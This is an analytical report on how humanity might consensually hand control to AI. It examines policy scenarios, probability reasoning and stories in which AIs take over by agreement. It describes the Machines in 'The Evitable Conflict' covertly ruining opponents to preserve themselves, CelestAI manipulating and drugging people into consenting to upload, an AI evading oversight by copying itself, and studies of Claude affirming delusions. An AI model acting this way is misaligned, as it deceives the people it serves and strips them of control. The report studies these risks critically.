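# Scenarios in which humanity gives up control to AI by agreement

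## What a handover by agreement is and how to read stories about it

Suppose a software company offers a hospital a program that schedules its operating theatres. The program costs less than the planning office, cuts the wait for surgery from seven weeks to three, and can be cancelled at a month's notice. Almost any manager would sign. A few years later, the planners have found other work and the surgeons' rotas are based on the program's timetable. The hospital can still cancel the contract, but nobody there could run the theatres without the program.

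A handover by agreement happens when a company, a country or the whole human species loses control to AI, and those who held the control consented to each step. Novelists, philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters have described how this might happen. In the more familiar story, the robot uprising, AI takes control by force. A handover doesn't require any AI to overpower anyone, but it may well end as a takeover, which means that one or more AIs gain control that humans cannot take back, whether by force, deceit or consent.

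Official documents recognise both possibilities, but not equally. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include both people passively ceding it and AI systems actively undermining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, draws the same distinction, but its section on loss of control covers the active kind. Over-reliance on AI for important decisions appears there only in a footnote, with some discussion under human autonomy. "Passive" is also a slightly odd word for most of the stories, because in them someone signs an agreement.

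The usual explanation for why people would keep agreeing to hand over control is competition. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that a firm that won't let AI guide its decisions falls behind one that will, and a government that strips AI out of its armed forces faces rivals that have kept it. Each decision to hand work to AI saves time or money. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and switching the systems off eventually becomes possible but ruinous, like switching off the power grid.

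### What the terms mean

Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Only some handover stories require it, since a hospital can lock itself in to a fairly mediocre program. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. Misalignment greatly affects how a handover ends, but a handover can also happen with AIs that do exactly what people ask.

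Informed consent is agreement that someone gives freely, understanding what they agree to and what may follow. A handover by agreement requires consent, but that consent is often not informed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, points out that a person can act on their own values while holding a badly distorted picture of reality. For example, a minister may sincerely want safe AI but sign a handover because a misaligned AI said it was safe. Consent may also not be free, as when a company's only alternative is bankruptcy.

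Reversibility is the practical ability to undo an arrangement, not just the legal right to do so. The hospital still had the right to undo its arrangement but was no longer able to. Reversibility matters most because delegation by itself is ordinary and mostly harmless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about what it calls permanent disempowerment. People who delegate may keep real decision rights, replacements for the system, and institutions able to revise the deal. The loss becomes permanent when no realistic way of restoring human influence remains. By the paper's definition, this could happen to a population that is alive and prosperous.

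A handover by agreement is not bad by definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity keeps control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI, much as an airline passenger can choose where to go without being able to fly the plane. The paper also describes three kinds of disempowerment, drawn from the philosopher Adam Bales. In domination, AI systems exercise power over people; in incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want; in disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. A contented population whose AIs decide every major question might suffer only disenfranchisement, and reasonable people disagree about how much of a loss that is.

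### Ten good offers

In an example with illustrative numbers, people accept ten offers in a row. Each offer raises income by 5% and reduces the chance that people could still undo the arrangement by 10%. After all ten, income is 63% higher (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), and the chance of being able to undo the arrangement is 35% of what it was at the start (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

The slide depends on nobody putting a value on being able to go back. Suppose someone valued a guaranteed way out at one year's starting income, which is 100 on the scale below.

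| Offers accepted | Income | Chance of undoing | Income plus value of the way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 200 |
| 1 | 105 | 90% | 195 |
| 5 | 128 | 59% | 187 |
| 10 | 163 | 35% | 198 |

For someone who values the way out that highly, the first five offers are bad. The first, for example, brings in 5 but takes away 10. From the sixth onwards the offers are good, even for them, because income has grown and there is less of a way out left to lose. Taking all ten still leaves a small loss. So the time to refuse is early, when refusing looks fussiest. This depends on how much the person values the way out. Someone who values it at less than half a year's income should take all ten, which can be sensible for a person with good grounds to think the arrangement will never need undoing.

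An older puzzle with the same structure is the self-torturer, which Warren Quinn posed in 1990. As the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) retells it, a man wears an electrical device with a dial, and every week someone offers him £10,000 to turn it up a notch. Each notch permanently adds a tiny current that he can barely feel, if at all. If he keeps taking the money, he ends up in agony and regrets it. In Quinn's version, he can try the higher settings each week before deciding, so he knows how much they hurt. Knowing this doesn't protect him, because comparing one notch with the next never gives him a reason to stop.

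### Fiction, illustration and forecast

Accounts of handover come in three kinds, and a complaint that is fair against one is often silly against another.

Some of these stories are fiction that tests an idea. "Friendship Is Optimal", in which people agree to let an AI upload their minds, needs no date or probability, and it fails only if its idea proves unsound when examined. Others illustrate a type of failure by showing how a mechanism could work. They are not predictions, just as an engineer who lists how a spacecraft might break is not predicting that it will. A few are forecasts with dates, of which *AI 2027* is the best known, and these can be proved wrong if the events don't happen when predicted.

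Planning scenarios are illustrations, though readers often mistake them for forecasts. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five futures for civil servants to test policies against. It builds them from six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes and how much autonomy people grant it. It describes them as "not predictions" and does not assess their likelihood. It leaves out UK government intervention so that departments can add their own and see what changes.

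Two of the five scenarios contain something like a handover. In "Transformation Economy", AI systems generally do what their operators intend. People keep final approval of high-level strategic decisions but override the AI less and less. In "Take-Off", the leading AI has concealed goals that it acquired by accident in training. People nominally keep the right to sign off, but they almost always rubber-stamp recommendations they struggle to understand. The two scenarios would look much the same to the official giving approval.

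The think tank CFG built a similar set, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, and its method shows why readers shouldn't infer probabilities from such collections. CFG began with nine yes-or-no questions about the future, which give 512 combinations, and discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It dropped a world with powerful, openly downloadable models and no large-scale misuse because it thought misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted a manageable number of scenarios, not because it thought that world unlikely. The proportion of grim futures in the set therefore reflects the set's purpose.

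There is still a good reason to prefer several scenarios to one. Someone who knows only one vivid story will tend to see only its remedy, and *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) observes that a remedy for one scenario can make another worse. For example, restricting the best models to governments and trusted parties guards against some dangers but increases the concentration of power.

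### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave 142 students a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. People judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone because the combination fits the description better.

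Statistical training reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. In a version with a rating scale, 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made it. Critics have replied that "probable" has several everyday meanings, and that some people who get the Linda problem wrong are answering a different question. That seems fair about Linda, but it applies less well to another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, which is also closer to the subject of this report.

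In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. Using a percentage scale, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The answers averaged 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion plus suspension (geometric means, which stop a few high guesses from dominating). Adding a cause cannot raise the true probability, but it more than tripled the average estimate.

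Readers can easily make this mistake with a handover story because it is a long chain of causes. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from those before it, every step seems likely, but the whole story has only an 11% chance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus brings up Linda in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* because people love concrete, vivid scenarios and are poor at estimating probabilities from them.

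The story may be unlikely even if its ending is not, because many routes may lead to the same ending. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of each way of thinking. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith modelled catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring six conditions to hold together. The AI researcher Nate Soares argued from a model in which any one of several conditions could bring about ruin. With ten independent routes at 11% each, the chance that at least one comes true is over 68%. Tversky and Kahneman noted that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome that needs a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can arise in many unlikely ways.

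The 11% estimate is also easy to get wrong. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* argues that people who multiply the probabilities of stages rarely raise their estimates for the later stages enough to reflect how the world would have changed if the earlier ones had happened. This objection applies strongly to handovers, because each acceptance creates dependence that makes the next one easier. If the first three steps each have an 80% chance, and the remaining seven each have a 97% chance given the steps before them, the chance of all ten is 41%.

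But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns of the opposite error, in which slightly overestimating each of many routes greatly inflates the total. If each of those ten routes deserved 5%, the 68% should have been 40%. The routes are also unlikely to be independent, because each probably needs AI good enough to be worth handing things to, and if that fails, they all fail. An estimate of how likely the ending is would be much more useful if it identified the steps the routes share.

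### Three questions for every case

The first question to ask about any of these accounts is how people handed over control: who made the offer, what people got in return, and whether they could really have refused.

A warning sign is evidence available to the participants, before control was lost, that the arrangement was going wrong. Narrators tend to tell the reader things that no character knows, and these do not count as warning signs. In "Take-Off", the AI's hidden goals do not count, but the leaked memo does, because it suggests that the system tried to evade oversight by copying itself to an outside server. People in the scenario see such incidents but dismiss them as isolated or spurious.

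The last question is how plausible informed people find the path. For fiction, this question applies only to the mechanism, since nobody proposes that the plot will occur. On loss of control in general, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that experts disagree widely. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. Others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The monitoring argument is decent when an AI hides what it is doing, but weaker when everybody can see the arrangement and has approved it.

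## Following advice that is always right: "The Evitable Conflict" and "The Whispering Earring"

In Isaac Asimov's 1950 short story "The Evitable Conflict", set in 2052, four giant computers called the Machines plan the world economy, one for each of four regions. Everybody can see this arrangement and nearly everybody likes it. Earth has no unemployment, famine or war. The Machines cannot enforce their instructions. Factory owners follow them because the instructions are good, and an owner who ignored them would do worse.

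Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed some small mistakes. World Steel has made 20,000 tons too much steel. A canal in Mexico is two months late, a mercury mine in Spain is producing too little, and a food plant in Tientsin has laid off workers. None of this matters much by itself. The extra steel, for example, would last the world a few days at most. But the Machines should not make mistakes, and Byerley fears that if they are failing, the old wars will come back, this time with atomic weapons.

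Byerley asks the manufacturer to check the Machines. Its research director replies that no human could, because engineers used one artificial brain to design a more complicated one and repeated this through ten steps. Byerley then asks a Machine to explain the steel error, and it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation." So he tours the regions to find out whether people are feeding the Machines bad data.

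Everyone he visits has a local excuse. In Shanghai, Ching Hso-lin cheerfully calls his job a sinecure. Waste in his region has risen from about 0.001% of output to under 0.1%, and he attributes this to the yeast industry growing to twenty times its old size. He also mentions Rama Vrasayana, an iodine producer who went out of business when a more efficient plant opened in the same city and who, oddly, was never warned by the Machine. In the Tropics, Lincoln Ngoma blames the canal's delay on its engineer, Francisco Villafranca, who swore that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time. Ngoma considers the Machine a labour-saving device that his people could do without if they had to.

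Byerley notices that Vrasayana, Villafranca, someone at the mining company and five directors of World Steel all belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He concludes that its members are trying to discredit the Machines by deliberately ignoring their instructions, and he plans to outlaw the Society.

### Susan Calvin's explanation

Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, disagrees with Byerley. She thinks the Machines are making the "errors" deliberately, each just large enough to push an opponent out of a position of influence. Asimov's robots obey a First Law that forbids them to harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Machines work for everyone, so Calvin reasons that their version of the law must protect humanity as a whole. In her view, economic disruption harms humanity most, and the destruction of the Machines would be its most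 likely cause, so their first duty is to preserve themselves.

The Society can't resist by disobeying, either. The Machines learn how far each executive tends to stray from instructions and adjust the instructions to compensate. If a director always makes 10% more steel than instructed, the Machine sets the target about 9% below the amount needed.

Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because people were always at the mercy of economic forces, climate and war, which they didn't understand but the Machines do. She adds that people don't know what humanity's ultimate good requires. It might be a world of farmers or one vast city, and people would resist the change because they were used to something else. The Machines keep quiet about all this because the knowledge would hurt people's pride. Byerley calls this horrible, but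 Calvin replies, "Perhaps how wonderful!", because every conflict can now be avoided.

Her case deserves to be taken seriously. The opponents lose status but keep a living. Vrasayana, for example, now works as an engineer in the rival plant, on lower pay. These losses must be weighed against the risk of nuclear war. The European official, Madame Szegeczowska, also accepts the arrangement with a fairly clear idea of what it means. She compares her region to Greece under Roman rule, which she calls a sort of death, but a restful one that lasted some four hundred years.

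However, the evidence fits other explanations equally well. A Machine with almost any goal would be more likely to achieve it if it survived, so it would have reason to get rid of people who might switch it off and to avoid explaining itself. We would expect Vrasayana's bankruptcy from either a misaligned Machine or one devoted to humanity. Calvin admits that she is guessing. Her theory could also explain almost any future disaster as a small harm that prevented a larger one. The First Law makes her guess a good one inside the story, but nobody has found a way to build such a law into a real AI and verify that it holds.

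People in Asimov's world also never agreed to the law the Machines follow, or heard of it. They accepted robots on the understanding that a robot cannot harm a person. In "Robbie", an earlier story in the same collection, a father gives his wife this assurance about their daughter's robot nursemaid. The Machines' law protects *humanity* instead, which allows a Machine to ruin an individual for the general good.

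Calvin's reply that mankind never had a say, because it was always subject to forces such as climate, seems to me the weakest part of her case. The Machines single out people who oppose them and arrange for them to lose their jobs, which climate doesn't do. Before the Machines, a group that disliked where the economy was heading could organise and sometimes change its direction. The Machines take away that influence, however small it was.

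The participants knew about the warning signs, which were the errors, Villafranca's complaint and the Machines' refusal to explain. The regional officials dismissed each one separately, and when Byerley put them together he blamed the wrong party. He is also not an ideal human check on the Machines, since Calvin believes he is a robot.

### An earring that warns its wearer

The Machines conceal what they are doing, while the earring in "The Whispering Earring" starts with a warning. The story, which appears in Scott Alexander's (2012) blog post *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, describes a magical topaz earring that whispers to whoever puts it on, "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer leaves it on, it never repeats that suggestion.

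From then on it advises the wearer on their decisions, and it is always right. Its advice may not be the best possible, but it is always better than what the wearer would have come up with alone. Its only aim is the wearer's happiness, so if someone would be happiest doing a sloppy job and going home to bed, the earring recommends that.

The earring first advises on major decisions, then on bedtimes and breakfast. Eventually it switches to a language of hisses and clicks that stand for single muscle movements, which the wearer follows by reflex. Wearers usually end up rich and much loved, with large, happy families. A chronicle of 274 wearers records no one who regretted taking the advice. But a visitor named Kadmi Rachumion questions the priests who prepare bodies for burial, and they admit that the wearers' brains are deformed. The neocortex, which people need for deliberate thought, has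 wasted away, while the parts that handle reflexes have swollen. Kadmi wears the earring for two hours, takes it off and recommends locking it in the deepest vault.

The warning fails because it comes on the first day, when the wearer has no particular reason to trust an earring. Only people who ignore it go on to see evidence that the earring is always right, and by then the earring has stopped giving the warning. A careful wearer could still work out that the warning was right, since if the next hundred suggestions were right, the first one probably was too.

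The chronicle has no case of anyone disobeying the earring without regretting it. But everyone who kept the earring on had disobeyed its first suggestion, which was to take it off, so the chronicle, taken literally, implies that they all regretted keeping it on. Either the chronicler forgot to count that first suggestion, or the wearers had a regret that nobody wrote down, despite their enviable lives.

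Kadmi learns more than the wearers do because he compares many of them, including the dead, while each wearer sees only that their own life is going well. The priests have the most important evidence but don't share it until he asks.

One of the story's first readers, gjm11, proposed using the earring safely by committing in advance to wear it only a day or two a week, and to take it off for a month if it ever recommended something without a plausible rationale. This might well work, because instructions to single muscles would trigger the month off. The plan is meant to keep the choice to wear the earring reversible, and it depends on making the commitment before the advice gets good. gjm11 also wondered whether the earring would still start by telling someone with such a plan to take it off.

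### Whether the wearer loses anything

Another reader, celandine13, wasn't sure there was anything to avoid. As long as a successful, happy life was being lived, celandine13 saw no reason to care who was living it, and thought it even better if half a brain and an earring could manage it. Alexander replied by asking whether celandine13 would swallow a parasitic worm that ate their brain, absorbed their goals and then lived about the same life, only better.

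*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"* gives a fuller defence of the bargain. It argues that if a computer program gives the same output as an abacus for every input, it would be silly to deny that the program is a real abacus. Likewise, a superintelligence that can reproduce someone's behaviour, memories, goals and values must contain a very faithful model of that person. Its author would regard a good enough model of themselves as being them in most or all of the ways they care about. The earring does not impose goals foreign to the wearer, so on this view the wearer may survive in the earring after the neocortex is gone.

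A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Contra The Usual Interpretation* pointed out a gap in this argument. The earring pursues the wearer's goals but makes more effective decisions than the wearer would have made, so the commenter would not count it as an upload, meaning a copy of the person's mind that runs on a machine. Commenters on another LessWrong post, *sadly the whispering earring*, discussed the same difference using Greg Egan's science fiction, in which people carry a jewel that learns to copy their brain's responses until it can replace the brain. Unlike the earring, the jewel makes the same decisions its owner would. This objection seems right to me. A program that always plays better chess than you isn't a copy of you, even if it has the same goal of winning.

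The earring's first suggestion, that the wearer take it off, also counts against the defence, because in the story the earring is always right about what is better for the wearer. Anyone who thinks the wearer loses nothing has to explain that suggestion. One possible explanation, which doesn't depend on identity, is that the earring offers better choices but not necessarily the best ones, as the reader pktechgirl noted. Someone who would have grown wiser through their own mistakes might eventually have chosen better than the earring. A commenter on *sadly the whispering earring* asked what the earring would say to someone with a modern view of what it takes to survive as the same person. If it didn't tell that person to take it off, that would be good evidence for the defence.

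The ruined brains may make the earring too easy to reject. A reader called ari_rahikkala complained that they give people an obvious reason never to put it on, and proposed glasses that change how things look according to their consequences. Hucksters would look like hucksters, and salad would taste amazing. The glasses would have a dial running from 0, for natural perception, to 1, and the wearer would choose each turn. Like the self-torturer's dial, this one has no obvious stopping point, but each notch makes life easier and the wearer still feels in charge. People would probably find the glasses much harder to refuse than the earring, and it is harder to say what wearers would lose.

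### What people ask Claude to decide

Readers have already applied "The Whispering Earring" to existing AI. *Contra The Usual Interpretation* was partly a response to a LessWrong post by Dentosal, who treated the story as a parable about handing one's planning and self-management to Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper written partly by Anthropic researchers, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Another AI model rated how far Claude might be distorting users' beliefs, and how far users were handing over moral judgments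 or personal decisions.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or supplied made-up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Some heavily dependent users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, a decision about as minor as the breakfast choices on which the earring advises.

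The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average in all three categories. Ratings stayed above average even where users had clearly adopted false beliefs, but fell well below average where users had acted against their own values, for example by sending messages that Claude had written and then regretting it. The ratings are limited evidence because only some users give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less accommodating answer.

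This is weak evidence about advice that is always right, because much of the advice was wrong. Claude distorted beliefs mostly by agreeing with what users already thought, for example that their family or the government was persecuting them, and the earring would never do that. The ratings do support an assumption in both stories, that users' satisfaction is poor evidence that nothing is going wrong.

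By the study's definition, the public in "The Evitable Conflict" is disempowered if Calvin is right, since people hold false beliefs about what the Machines are doing. The earring is a harder case because losing a skill isn't disempowerment by itself under this definition. The study's example is someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. The loss counts only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately, judge what matters, or act on their values, which is presumably true of a wearer whose neocortex has wasted away.

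High ratings could also affect training, because developers use people's preferences to shape how AI models behave. The researchers tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will favour, on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over. Picking the answers that this model scored highest barely changed how often replies were disempowering. This suggests that, at least on these prompts, such training would do little to make Claude behave like the earring or to prevent it.

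### Whether people lose the skill

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that would give answers on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had started with the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations, and they also skipped more problems.

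That gap was probably an overestimate, because the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could pass this filter by using the AI. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, fixed this problem by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

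Performance seemed to depend on how people used the AI. Those who mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the people who had worked alone. But participants chose how to use it, so the less motivated may have been more likely to ask for answers.

All this happened within about 15 minutes, and nobody's pay depended on getting the problems right. Some people may have missed out on practice, or felt less like trying once the help was gone, without losing any ability they had before. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) similarly argues that these and other recent experiments do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss.

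In colonoscopy, AI can highlight possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a longer test, which followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it in the three months after. A drop of that size would matter to patients, but the study wasn't randomised, and a change in the season or the mix of patients could explain some of it.

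Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The experienced doctors' rate was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group had become significantly better or worse.

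The Norwegian result is only partly reassuring, because it is still compatible with a fall of roughly five percentage points among the experienced doctors. The AI also hadn't improved their detection rate, so they may never have relied on it much.

Ngoma could test his claim that the Tropics can do without the Machine in the same way, by switching it off for a few months and measuring what happens. This test would be much riskier in Ching's region, where the Machine plans the food supply of 1.7 billion people.

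## Agreeing to be uploaded: "Friendship Is Optimal"

In "Friendship Is Optimal", a novella published in 2012 by a writer using the name Iceman, an AI offers people a permanent move into a computer game. The move destroys their bodies, so they can't try it and then go back, whereas a region that switched off its Machine could switch it back on if people began to go hungry. The AI has to ask first, and almost everyone on Earth eventually says yes.

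The story is fan fiction about *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*, a children's cartoon that had unexpectedly attracted adult fans. According to TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal*, a fan-written guide to the plot, the toy company Hasbro wants to make money from these fans, so it commissions an online game from the studio Hofvarpnir. The studio's chief executive, Hanna, is one of the world's leading AI experts. She builds an AI, usually called CelestAI, to run the game in the form of the cartoon's ruler, Princess Celestia. She gives it a single drive to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies".

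Everyone involved has a decent reason to take the next step. Hasbro gets a game that stands out because it isn't mainly about killing. Hanna gets to build a well-meaning AI before somebody careless builds a worse one. Players get a world that suits them remarkably well. Later, customers pay to spend time inside the game at Equestria Experience centres. Finally, CelestAI invents a way to move a person's mind into the game permanently, which the story calls emigration, and negotiates a deal to offer it to the public. Hanna's colleague Lars dislikes the deal but accepts it because it will make him rich and he can take the credit.

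Most people emigrate, and a few decades later the last human on Earth dies. CelestAI then starts turning the planet into computer hardware.

### Who says yes first

Many of the first emigrants are terminally ill. For someone with weeks to live, the offer seems like a good one. People in the game don't age and are always in perfect health, and "dying" means some pain and a trip to hospital. A patient may doubt that the pony in the game would really be them, a doubt that also applies to the wearer of the earring. But even a patient who thinks there is only a 10% chance that it would be them is giving up a few bad weeks for that chance of a very long life.

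Others want to escape the lives they have. Rachel, a girl whose mother abuses her, runs away to a centre and becomes a winged foal named Almond Tart. David is lonely and has had no luck with dating. CelestAI tells him that he has been lied to and that girls don't want a nice, sweet guy. The story doesn't reveal whether CelestAI is right, but the claim persuades him.

David also leaves Earth partly to be with Butterscotch, a pony in the game. Their romance began after he stood up for her when others were bullying her. She isn't yet a person when he leaves, because CelestAI gives her a full mind of her own only after he emigrates. CelestAI then edits the constant bullying out of her past, including the bullying David defended her from.

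Years later, LessWrong users debated whether AI romantic partners are good for their users. In *All of iceman's Comments + Replies*, Iceman asked what the alternative was, since many men were already suffering. Roman Leventov replied that AI partners would give companies a steady income from treating the symptoms of loneliness while its causes remained. Both points apply to David, who is probably happier as a pony than he was before, but CelestAI's goal gives it little reason to help him find a girlfriend on Earth.

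### How each departure makes staying worse

People with essential but unsatisfying jobs leave too, and life gets worse for everyone who relied on their work. Money loses value because there is less to buy and there are fewer people selling. Lars has made a fortune from emigration and complains that he can't use it to make himself happy.

Suppose a town has 100 residents. One is dying and will emigrate whatever the others do. A second will go once one neighbour has gone, a third once two have, and so on, up to the last, who will go only after the other 99 have left. Everyone ends up emigrating, although 99 of the 100 would have stayed if nobody else had gone. Each could truthfully sign a form saying that they understood the move and preferred it to staying.

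A small change can stop this. If the second resident will leave only after two neighbours have gone, only the dying patient leaves. But CelestAI then needs to persuade just one more person for everyone else to follow, and it can choose whoever is easiest to persuade.

This is a problem for any rule that relies on individual consent, even if the rule is very good. The residents might have protected the town by agreeing together to stay, but CelestAI asks them one at a time.

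### A rule about words

CelestAI may not upload anyone who hasn't agreed in speech or writing, and it may not directly coerce anyone into agreeing. Hanna presumably meant to protect people's freedom to refuse, but any statement of agreement that CelestAI didn't directly coerce satisfies her rule. The person doesn't have to understand the statement, be sober, or have anything tolerable to go back to if they refuse.

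The rule stops CelestAI from uploading people without their consent, but it barely limits what CelestAI can do to get it. CelestAI can therefore treat a person's agreement as one more outcome to bring about, whereas someone who writes a rule like this probably pictures the person hearing an offer, thinking it over and answering.

CelestAI can ask again after each refusal, but uploading is permanent, so a person only has to agree once. If someone has a 2% chance of agreeing in any given month, they have a 91% chance of agreeing within ten years (1 − 0.98^120 ≈ 0.91).

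A recorded yes is a measurable proxy for what people want. It usually works well enough between people, because someone asking a favour has limited power over the other person's mood and circumstances, but CelestAI has a great deal of power over both.

Lars finds ponies girly and doesn't want to become one, but as the world outside empties, his money buys less and less. At one of the centres, an enraged restaurant owner smashes a pony statue with a frying pan, then threatens Lars with the pan. CelestAI also forces Lars to come to a centre just to talk to it. He protests that it is coercion to arrange events so that people give in, and CelestAI explains that it isn't under the definition in its program. At a centre, he drinks a single virtual beer and gets drunk, apparently because CelestAI has injected a large amount of real alcohol into his blood. While drunk, he agrees to emigrate.

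### The usual conditions of informed consent

In medicine, consent generally counts as informed if the patient is capable of deciding, has heard the relevant facts, understands them, chooses freely and agrees. Research volunteers can normally also withdraw. Hanna's rule guarantees only the agreement and, by banning direct coercion, a small part of free choice.

Lars is drunk and Rachel is a child, so neither is in a position to decide whether to be uploaded, just as neither could properly consent to a tattoo.

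CelestAI sometimes has to tell the truth, but it can choose which truths to tell. It doesn't tell Lars that it can change his brain to make him enjoy being a pony, and he finds out only after a bad first month. It also alters every newcomer to some extent, so that they can move their new bodies straight away, know the right social gestures, and find ponies physically attractive. The last change is especially relevant to anyone deciding whether to emigrate.

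The offer would be hard to understand even if the seller were honest. A patient considering an operation can ask people who have had it, but people who have emigrated are less reliable witnesses because the procedure changed some of what they like. Chatoyance, another fan-fiction writer, built the sequel "Caelum Est Conterrens" around this difficulty. Its main character, a middle-aged woman called Síofra, loves the game and tries to work out what moving there for good would mean and whether she can trust the AI offering it.

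Whether someone chooses freely depends partly on who made the alternative so bad. A surgeon who offers to treat a patient's cancer does nothing wrong, even though the patient can hardly refuse. A surgeon who poisoned the patient before offering treatment would be acting wrongly. For the terminally ill, and for Rachel, CelestAI is like the first surgeon. For Lars it is much closer to the second, because its own offers emptied the world he lived in.

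Emigrants cannot withdraw, because they no longer have a body to return to. Their only way out is death, which CelestAI grants to some who ask, but only when it is convinced that death would satisfy their values.

### Lars asks to be changed

Lars hates his first month as a pony named Hoppy Times. CelestAI may change an uploaded mind only if the person agrees and, at a fundamental level, wants the change. It tells Lars that he would have refused such a change at the start. He complains that the month has been terrible and demands to know why it didn't arrange for him to come to want one. CelestAI just stares at him, and he realises that it did. After CelestAI changes him at his request, he spends most of his time getting drunk and having sex.

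In most respects this second agreement is better than the first. Lars knows what life as a pony is like and what the change is for. A rule that tested only whether people were capable and well informed would probably accept it. The agreement fails because CelestAI arranged the misery he wants to escape, and he can't escape it by going home.

The change produced his later happiness, so that happiness isn't evidence that he chose well. The same problem applies to the contented earring wearers, though their happiness came from good advice and a shrinking neocortex.

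In CelestAI's defence, people often let each other learn from unpleasant experience, as when a parent lets a child go out without a coat. Leaving Lars unhappy indefinitely would also have been worse than changing him. But the child can come back inside, and will one day be able to make such decisions without the parent.

Some readers concluded that the rule needed tightening. *Friendship is Optimal*, a post on the forum for a science-fiction setting called the Eldraeverse, compares CelestAI with the Transcend, a superhuman mind in that setting. The Transcend would also happily offer friendship and ponies, but with "rather tighter consent rules" and ethical constraints.

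The rule is hard to make strict enough. A breath test would have stopped Lars from agreeing that evening, but CelestAI could have asked again the next day. A compulsory month's wait would have given him time to think, but his money would have lost more of its value in the meantime. An independent adviser might have helped while there were still any on Earth. The most useful addition would probably be to make a refusal last, say for ten years, so that CelestAI would gain nothing by asking repeatedly. In the town of 100 people, CelestAI could still get around this by waiting to ask each resident until enough of their neighbours had left.

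### What people could have noticed

Hanna had the clearest warning. She had built an AI called Loki for an earlier game, *The Fall of Asgard*, and it showed signs of wanting to take over the world before the studio shut it down. She could also have tested her consent rule before anyone's life depended on it, by checking, for example, whether CelestAI would accept consent from a drunk colleague.

The story hints that Hanna roughly foresaw the outcome and preferred it to what a less friendly AI would do. The plot gives her view some support. A depressed programmer accidentally creates another AI, which CelestAI destroys just before it releases a plague to force everyone's face into something like a smile. Hanna eventually emigrates too and becomes Princess Luna, Celestia's sister.

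Hasbro didn't need any expertise in AI to be worried. A character from its children's game was negotiating a deal to destroy customers' bodies.

Governments could have counted the people who were leaving and checked which jobs they had done. Their main difficulty would have been deciding when to ban emigration. The early emigrants included dying patients, whom any government would find hard to refuse. By the time the losses were serious, a ban would have meant keeping people in a failing economy against their will.

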